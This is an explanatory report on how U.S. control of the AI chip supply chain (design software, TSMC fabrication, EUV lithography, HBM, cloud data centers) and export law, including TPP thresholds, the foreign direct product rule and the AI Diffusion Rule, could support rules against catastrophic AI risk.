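# U.S. control over the AI supply chain and what it makes possible in catastrophic-risk policy

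## What U.S. leverage over AI consists of

U.S. leverage over artificial intelligence (AI) is the American government's ability to change what AI developers do, at home and abroad, by supplying, withholding or attaching conditions to things they need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The most important of these are specialized computer chips. American companies design most of them, own most of the data centers that house them, and use them to train the most capable AI models. The best-known use of this leverage is export controls, which require a government license to send certain items abroad. Some researchers think the United States could also use it to enforce rules meant to prevent AI disasters in countries where Congress has no authority.

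A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without training it again. Researchers call the computing work that goes into training or running a model "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An AI chip is a processor built for that arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and analysts measure other companies' chips in "H100-equivalents". Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

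Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading ones, own few chips and rent them over a network from cloud providers, which run large data centers and sell time on the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share held by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power those companies rent overseas.

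Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Using a model to help build a biological weapon would be misuse. The term excludes job losses, bias and copyright, which take up much of the ordinary debate about AI regulation.

### The chain of reasoning

In the argument for using the supply chain to reduce catastrophic risk, each step depends on the one before it. Training a frontier model takes scarce inputs. The companies that supply them answer to U.S. law or operate in countries that Washington can influence. The U.S. government can therefore see who gets the inputs, cut off a buyer, or set conditions on sales. This lets it enforce safety rules abroad, because a developer who ignores them loses the inputs needed to keep up.

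The scarcity claim is the most vulnerable, because control over large chip purchases matters much less if the cost of training a dangerous model falls far enough or a developer publishes the model's weights.

U.S. legal reach over the AI supply chain depends on more than where companies are headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates the location of a firm's headquarters from the location of production. Swiss-headquartered companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam is linked to one position through its firms and hosts four on its territory. The report states that "Neither connection alone establishes government control." This also applies to the United States, whose firms design chips that a Taiwanese company makes on Dutch machines. Washington's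 control over the whole process therefore depends on export law that reaches foreign factories and on allies' cooperation.

The power to monitor and block sales fails if buyers turn to smugglers or a rival supplier. It also fails if the government lacks the legal authority or staff to use its position in the supply chain.

Even if all of that holds, the U.S. government still has to want a safety rule, write one that reduces the danger, and be able to tell whether a foreign developer is complying. The developer, or its government, has to prefer compliance to doing without American chips. Controlling the supply chain doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

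### Why compute is the usual target

AI developers need chips, data, algorithms (the methods and code for training) and skilled people. The standard case for focusing on chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The argument rests on four properties of compute.

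Compute is detectable. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. It sits in a building the size of several football fields, and the owner has to get permits and a power supply for it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, though they concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images of a data center also don't show which models are running inside it. An inspector needs the operator's cooperation to find that out, which raises privacy concerns.

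Computing power is also excludable, so whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published paper can spread at almost no cost, even after its authors take it down. In the 1970s, for example, the U.S. government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

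Compute is also easier to measure than the talent of a research team, for which nobody has an equivalent unit. Chips have published specifications and an inspector can count them, so rules can use numbers, such as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies.

The last property is that the supply chain is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the most advanced chipmaking tools, and newcomers need years and billions of dollars to catch up. This means that regulators have only a few firms to deal with and that buyers have few alternative suppliers.

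The paper rates the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

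These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and several are debatable. The ratings for trained models matter most for safety policy. Few companies can produce a frontier model, but a copy of one is hard to detect and only moderately easy to withhold. Control over chips is therefore strongest before and during training.

Some of this leverage remains after a model is trained, because running it also takes chips. A service with many users needs thousands of them, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a small group that had stolen a model's weights and wanted to use it quietly.

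### A training run in numbers

A training run of 10^26 FLOP can be used to estimate how visible large runs are. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report runs of that size to the government. The estimate assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about what an H100 achieves at 40 percent of its rated peak.

A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 8,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations. A developer who wants the model in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need about 29,000 chips.

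Those chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, or hundreds of millions in total. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the whole cluster would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling and networking. No terrorist cell or university department could assemble a cluster that size unnoticed. A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but with 5,000 chips the same run would take around 19 months, and by then competitors would have moved ahead.

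But 29,000 chips is a small share of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the global total, so the run would use about 0.6 percent of Google's capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is enough for more than twenty clusters of this size, if the buyers could bring the chips together. Chip controls can plausibly keep small actors away from the frontier, but preventing a determined state from doing a single run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder.

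The threshold is also outdated. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A rule using that number would have missed them, and an inspector looking for clusters of 29,000 chips might have missed them too.

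### Surveillance, denial and bargaining

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) called this sort of power "weaponized interdependence" in a general account they developed for banking and the internet. They argued that global networks concentrate power in a few hubs, because new users tend to join whichever service already has the most users and traffic then flows through those services. Companies build the hubs for efficiency, and governments with authority over the hubs later discover that they can use them against other countries.

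Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use its control over a hub. Through the panopticon effect, it collects information that passes through the hub. Through the chokepoint effect, it cuts an adversary off from the hub or penalizes those who use it.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send one another payment instructions. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the United States and its European allies together had enough authority over it to obtain its data and to shut countries out. With the internet, Washington could oblige American companies to hand over information without allied consent, but it had no domestic institutions through which to order those companies to cut other states off. A government therefore needs jurisdiction over a hub, as well as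 a law and an agency that can act on it. Where the hubs lie in several countries, the governments concerned may also have to agree.

AI chips resemble the SWIFT case more than the internet case. Export law already lets Washington deny access to them, and some of the hubs are in allied countries. Surveillance is possible in principle, since exporters have to describe their customers in license applications and cloud providers know who rents their machines. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that denial works only if a country has a near monopoly, not just a leading position. He thinks AI chips qualify, with Nvidia holding more than 85 percent of the market. By the same test, China controls a chokepoint because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

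A government that controls a hub can use it to bargain, as well as to surveil others or deny them access. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the "bargaining advantage" it brings, and a bargain requires an offer. In AI, the United States can offer conditional access, supplying chips or models to those who accept stated rules. The threat of being cut off gives buyers a reason to follow those rules only if doing so will preserve their access. A buyer that expects to lose access whatever it does may as well start building an alternative.

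Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sorts American views on AI exports into three strategies for using the U.S. advantage. Supporters of "control" would confine the best technology to a small club of allies. Supporters of "diffusion" would sell widely to make the world depend on American products. "Leverage" lies between the two and is the strategy that fits conditional access. Winter-Levy reports that two of its advocates, Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, want to use export licenses to spread safety and security practices. A country seeking American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft and make its data centers verify their customers' identities. O'Keefe would limit the conditions to global catastrophic risks.

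Washington could also use chips to bargain for things other than safety. Winter-Levy's list includes distance from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, support in UN votes and access to military bases. Each such concession uses up bargaining power that could have gone toward a safety condition, and the president's choice between them is political.

### What the controls have been for

So far, most U.S. controls on AI technology have been meant to hold back China rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to a proposal to govern AI by restricting hardware, with China gradually becoming the most important target, and to American policymakers' enthusiasm for chokepoints.

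The newest rule, which restricts the remote use of advanced chips, fits the pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in November 2026. BIS (2026) said that buyers must not get around existing limits by renting machines in third countries, and cited threats to U.S. national security. Its announcement does not mention accidents, loss of control or the safety of the models that customers might train. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the rule to concerns about the diversion of chips to China. One of the rule's provisions requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. This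 provision applies to customers by nationality, regardless of how cautious or reckless they are.

The two aims overlap in places. Winter-Levy writes that some supporters of control argue that fewer countries at the frontier would mean less pressure on each to skimp on testing. But he also writes that the race between the United States and China already gives both sides growing incentives to cut corners, and a policy meant to win that race could add to them.

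## Where AI chips come from and who controls each stage

Producing an AI chip involves companies in at least five countries. Nvidia's H100 was designed in California, a factory in Taiwan makes its processor on Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and most of its memory comes from South Korea. American companies dominate chip design and data centers, the two ends of the supply chain. Most of the manufacturing happens abroad, so the U.S. government needs either an ally's help or leverage over the manufacturer to control it.

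### Design

Chip designers rely on specialized software to lay out a chip's transistors, about 80 billion in the H100, and to check that the circuit will work. Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, which grew out of an Oregon company and now belongs to the German group Siemens. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told all three to stop selling to China without a license, but it dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. A rival would need years to catch up, partly because software companies have to work with a factory's engineers to match their software to its manufacturing process.

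Five companies design most of the world's AI chips. They had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66 percent of their computing capacity. The 85 percent market share that Fishman cites for Nvidia is probably higher because it leaves out chips that Google and Amazon develop for their own data centers. Google came second by volume, ahead of Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei are American, and the four American companies supplied about 94 percent of the chips in 2025.

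Nvidia could lose ground to other American chip companies without weakening Washington's control. Google gets its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, which is also American. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That is twice the previous quarter's total and 40 percent of all the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

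Design is also one of the easier stages for a newcomer to enter. Google designed its first TPU, had it made, and installed it in a data center in 15 months. But Google had American design software and a Taiwanese factory willing to make the chip. A government that wanted independence from the United States could pay for a decent design within a few years and still have nowhere to manufacture it.

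### Fabrication

Most chip designers own no factories. They send their design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its machines coat a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material. They repeat these steps for dozens of layers.

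Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. Inside each one, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot vapor gives off light that mirrors direct onto the silicon. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, after years of research, and chipmakers began using the machines for mass production only around 2019. A competitor starting today would know that the method works, which ASML did not, but a reasonable guess is that it would still need more than a decade to produce a machine ready for mass production.

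ASML depends on the United States for the light source in its EUV machines, which is made by Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Some of the underlying research came from American national laboratories, which worked with ASML and other companies in the 1990s. ASML couldn't easily move this work to Europe, so the U.S. government has legal and practical leverage over the company, but it has relied mainly on persuasion. The Dutch government controls exports of EUV machines from the Netherlands, and since 2019, at American urging, it has not let ASML ship any to China. Germany could also stop production, because the mirrors and lasers come from German companies.

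A factory needs many other machines to deposit material, etch it and inspect the result. The largest makers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all in California, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chipmakers worldwide spent a record $36.55 billion on manufacturing equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to industry figures reported in *AI chip race sends semiconductor equipment sales to record US$36.55 billion* (Li, 2026). Even American chipmakers get more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

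American chipmaking tools are the main reason TSMC has to pay attention to American law. An advanced manufacturing process has more than a thousand steps, and engineers tune each one to a particular machine. Replacing an American machine with a Japanese one, where one exists, means retesting the process and probably losing output for months. The machines also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's technicians, so a factory can't escape U.S. rules by stocking up. In 2020, after the U.S. government extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then one of its largest customers.

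Replacing TSMC would be slow even with full access to the tools. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it had already mastered the process in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3-nanometer capacity, the process Nvidia chose for its Rubin chips. As TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, more of this stage will come under direct U.S. jurisdiction.

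### Memory and packaging

A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows six stacks around the H100's processor, though the common versions of the chip use only five. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all HBM.

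HBM gets less attention than EUV machines but has recently held up production more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. By the end of the year, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of their chips' components. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. If established manufacturers with eager customers need this long to expand, a new one would need longer.

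U.S. export controls on HBM also restrict what companies in allied countries can sell. In December 2024 alone, Korea's Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, a volume that suggests they were stocking up. A new round of U.S. controls then effectively closed the Chinese market to Samsung's HBM.

TSMC also does the packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Its method, called CoWoS, places the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The four designers use most of this capacity. Epoch AI's components explorer puts their share at roughly 80 to 85 percent after TSMC's expansion in 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts it at over 90 percent by value for the same year. The same designers used only about 11 or 12 percent of the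 world's advanced processor manufacturing, so packaging is far more specific to AI. An AI company short of processors can outbid a phone maker for factory time, but one short of HBM or packaging has few other buyers to outbid and has to wait for someone to build more. TSMC relieved the worst of the packaging shortage in about a year.

### Servers and data centers

Workers then mount the chips on circuit boards and build them into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, and Dell and Supermicro are large American suppliers. Taiwan's exports reached $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of that, or about $190 billion, according to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026). This category includes ordinary computers as well as AI servers.

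Server assembly is the easiest stage to replace, because many companies can do it and a new assembly line takes months to set up. It also makes chips harder to track, because Nvidia often sells to an assembler or distributor, and the company that will finally run the chips may be two or three transactions away.

The last stage is installing the chips in data centers, where electricity is usually the constraint. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centers in different countries and finds that how long it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. Countries that can approve and connect a site quickly are therefore attractive to American companies, and where future AI chips are installed depends partly on American permitting.

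### Direct control and control through allies

The table shows who can restrict supply at each stage. The replacement times are rough judgments based on how long past projects took. They assume a well-funded newcomer that has lost access to the current suppliers at one stage but can still buy everything else.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who can restrict supply | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
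| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (U.S.); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Washington directly | 5 years or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (U.S.); Huawei (China) | Washington directly, except Huawei | 2 to 4 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The Dutch government; Washington through U.S. parts | More than 10 years |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (U.S.); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Washington and Tokyo | 5 years or more for a full set |
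| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan; Washington through U.S. tools and software | 5 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (U.S.) | South Korea; Washington directly for Micron and through U.S. tools for the rest | 3 to 5 years |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan; Washington through U.S. tools | 2 to 3 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (U.S.) | Mostly whoever controls the chips inside | Months |
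| Installation | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies (mostly U.S.) | The host country; Washington for U.S. companies | 1 to 3 years |

Chung writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States and its allies together control virtually every critical point in the advanced chip supply chain. The table supports this, but the claim depends heavily on including the allies. Without them, Washington could still hurt any AI developer by stopping exports of design software, Nvidia chips and Californian factory tools. It could not stop sales of a Dutch machine with no American parts, or production at a Korean factory that had managed to replace its American tools.

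Export controls on chipmaking equipment already have gaps. Chung notes that they allow some of ASML's older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, into China if the buyer doesn't use them for advanced production. Some industry experts think Huawei's AI chips can be made on these machines anyway. Chung wants a ban on exporting them to anywhere in China, which would work only if the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that make such machines, joined in.

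Allies have so far cooperated with the United States over China, where the Dutch and Japanese governments have security concerns of their own. It is much less clear that they would withhold machines or chips from a French or Indian developer because it had skipped a safety test. Washington could use its control over American tools and parts to apply some pressure without their consent, but each time it did, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have more reason to find suppliers outside the United States.

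The reliance on Taiwan also endangers the United States, since a war or blockade would cut off American buyers along with everyone else. China would probably suffer more. Using data on how industries buy from one another, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supply.

### Three ways a chip can be American

People call a chip American if it is in the United States, or if an American company owns or designed it. Most of the world's AI chips meet all three descriptions. For the rest, the kind of control the U.S. government has depends on which descriptions apply.

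Inspectors can visit a chip on American soil, and a court can order it switched off, whoever owns it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public information on about 500 large AI clusters to estimate that the United States hosted around 75 percent of their combined computing performance in March 2025 and China around 15 percent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and its Chinese data are especially incomplete. China's share appears to double to about 40 percent between 2019 and early 2022 and then fall sharply, but the researchers aren't sure the rise was real. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

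Epoch AI has since used customs records, which don't depend on owners disclosing what they have. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the records give a good idea of where they go next. By this count, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share at 18 percent by number of chips, which is higher than its share of computing power because many of its chips are weaker models. Customs records miss smuggled chips, but two quite different methods both place roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States.

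Epoch AI's *Data Centers* combines satellite images with building permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of individual sites. It began with 13 of the largest American sites and, as of early 2026, still covered a minority of the world's AI compute, so it is more useful for checking a particular data center than for working out national shares. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

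When an American company owns a chip, the U.S. government can give the company orders about it wherever the chip is. For instance, it could order Microsoft to cut off a customer of a data center in Ireland, although Irish and European law would also apply. A cloud company can also end a rental when the customer breaks a rule, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. This is partly why Chung argues for leasing computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips.

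The 71 percent figure for the five big American technology companies measures ownership, not location, and is close to the 72 percent installed in the United States only by coincidence. Few companies publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the numbers from other financial data. Financial analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue through 2024. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data center sales was around 21 percent. The researchers check this against Microsoft's total investment, then run simulations to get a range. These estimates are reasonable, but any errors in the analysts' figures carry over into them, and some of the chips belong partly to outside investors.

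The same method puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent, half the share estimated from customs data. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap. Five percent is about 1 million H100-equivalents, and adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones raises China's share to around 8 percent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud provider, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Both are reportedly interested in buying their own chips, and Anthropic planned to acquire a large number of TPUs in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. A regulator interested in dangerous training runs would need these usage estimates more than the ownership figures.

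Of the ways the United States can control AI chips, designing them covers the most chips but gives the least control over each one. Washington can refuse an export license or attach conditions to it, but once a foreign buyer has the chip abroad, it will keep working even if the buyer breaks those conditions. For example, CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes a deal announced in May 2025 under which the United Arab Emirates would import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Any that an Emirati company owned would be American only in design. An American inspector would need permission to see them, and the main penalty for breaking the terms would be losing the next shipment.

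That penalty is heavy because a country that stops buying AI chips quickly loses its share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a country that has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and buys nothing for a year will have 4 percent at the end of it, even if all its chips are still running.

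## How U.S. export law reaches chips made and sold abroad

The seller of an AI chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia may need a U.S. license, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of its annual defense bill, provides the authority for this. The act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

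BIS turns the act into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It can issue them overnight because the act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments. The act also exempts it from most court review. Companies complained that the first big set of chip controls, in October 2022, came too suddenly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A later administration can use the same exemption to drop a rule just as quickly.

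Nobody has tested whether BIS could use the act to enforce AI safety rules. The act's main purposes are national security and foreign policy, both broad terms. BIS justified the 2022 controls partly by the need to limit weapons of mass destruction, so a license condition meant to stop AI models from helping to build such weapons would probably fit those purposes. A condition about accidents or loss of control would have less precedent.

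### What triggers a license requirement

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an item on it needs a license usually depends on where it is going. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. China belongs to a group of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, and for most of the time since 2022 BIS has reviewed chip sales to that group under a "presumption of denial", which means an exporter can apply for a license but should expect a refusal.

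BIS can also restrict a specific buyer by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a license to sell that company even ordinary items. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and BIS added 140 more entities in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The list's weakness is that a newly registered front company won't be on it.

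Other controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license for many items they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer by its total computing power and physical size, and the computing threshold is roughly 1,500 to 3,000 H100s, depending on which of the chip's ratings one uses. This control is the closest to what a safety regulator would care about, because it applies to the cluster and not just the chip.

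Under the 2022 rules, U.S. citizens, permanent residents and companies also need a license to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even when they handle no American goods. ASML responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

Finally, BIS can send a company a letter saying that a particular sale needs a license. This "is informed" letter, as exporters call it, takes effect without a published rule. One sent to Nvidia in August 2022 stopped sales of A100 and H100 chips to China about six weeks before the public rules came out. The order that briefly cut China off from chip design software in May 2025 also came by letter.

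### The foreign direct product rule

All of these controls except the one on Americans themselves apply only to items under U.S. jurisdiction. These include anything in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent by value. A chip made in Taiwan may contain almost no American parts, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology.

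BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve versions of this rule, for targets that include Huawei, Russia, Iran and Chinese supercomputers. Most combine a test of how the item was made with a test of where it is going or who is involved. An item generally meets the production test if it is the immediate product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with an essential piece of equipment that is itself a product of such technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment. It doesn't matter where the equipment was built, so American toolmakers can't free their customers from the rule by moving production abroad.

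The rule applies to a factory that uses even one essential American machine, so it covers practically every advanced chip factory outside China. Chinese factories use American machines too, but BIS has much less power to punish a company it has already cut off than a foreign company that still depends on American suppliers. Violators can face criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation, and BIS can also put them on the Entity List.

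### How BIS measures a chip

The main threshold for AI chips is a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same score. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

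A chip with a score of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. The table compares approximate scores, based on manufacturers' specifications, with that threshold and with a higher limit that BIS introduced in January 2026 for possible sales to China.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | At or above 4,800? | Below 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | No | Yes |
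| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Yes | No |

A buyer could try to get around a limit on individual chips by using many small ones. To prevent this, the 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip needs a license if it has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 and a density of at least 3.2.

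Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, a little over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, about 10 percent below the density threshold. The chip therefore fell outside the license requirement.

The formula also leaves out memory. The H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a lot for running a finished model. The government stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said sales could resume.

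### Tracing one sale

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center company in Malaysia whose parent company is in Shanghai.

TSMC made the processors in Taiwan, and neither the seller nor the buyer is American. But TSMC's factory depends on American machines, so the chips meet the production test. Their score of 15,800 is far above the 4,800 threshold, so they are also on the control list.

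The next thing to check is the destination. Malaysia is not on the 2023 rule's list of countries, but the rule applies to a buyer anywhere if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule applies on this basis only if the seller has "knowledge" of the Chinese parent, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately not asking. A seller who ignored a Shanghai address in the buyer's ownership records could not easily claim that it lacked knowledge.

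The server maker therefore needs a license, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The maker would also have to check the Entity List and ask what the buyer planned to do with the servers. Those checks would still matter if the servers held weaker chips.

Whether the sale needs a license depends almost entirely on who owns the buyer. If the data center company had Malaysian owners instead, BIS would not in practice require a license, and the company could then rent the same 800 chips to a customer in Shanghai. BIS tried to narrow this gap with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

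### From the first chip rules to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules applied to chips that met the 4,800 threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same computing power, and sold them to China legally for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added performance density. It also extended the license requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS promised to presume approval for most of the added countries, where it mainly wanted to monitor sales and catch chips on their way to China.

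The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers could get more if they became approved operators by meeting security standards for their data centers.

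Even in the favored countries, the final recipient of certain shipments had to certify that it would not pass the chips to other countries or rent them out there, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If the shipments totaled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. BIS added an entry to the control list that required a license to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had already published them. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights produced abroad using controlled American chips, so a foreign lab could have needed U.S. permission to send its own model to another country.

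This rule is the closest the United States has come to conditional access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its goal as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Most of the conditions concerned theft and diversion, so they would have made a dangerous model harder to steal but would have done little to stop an approved company from training one.

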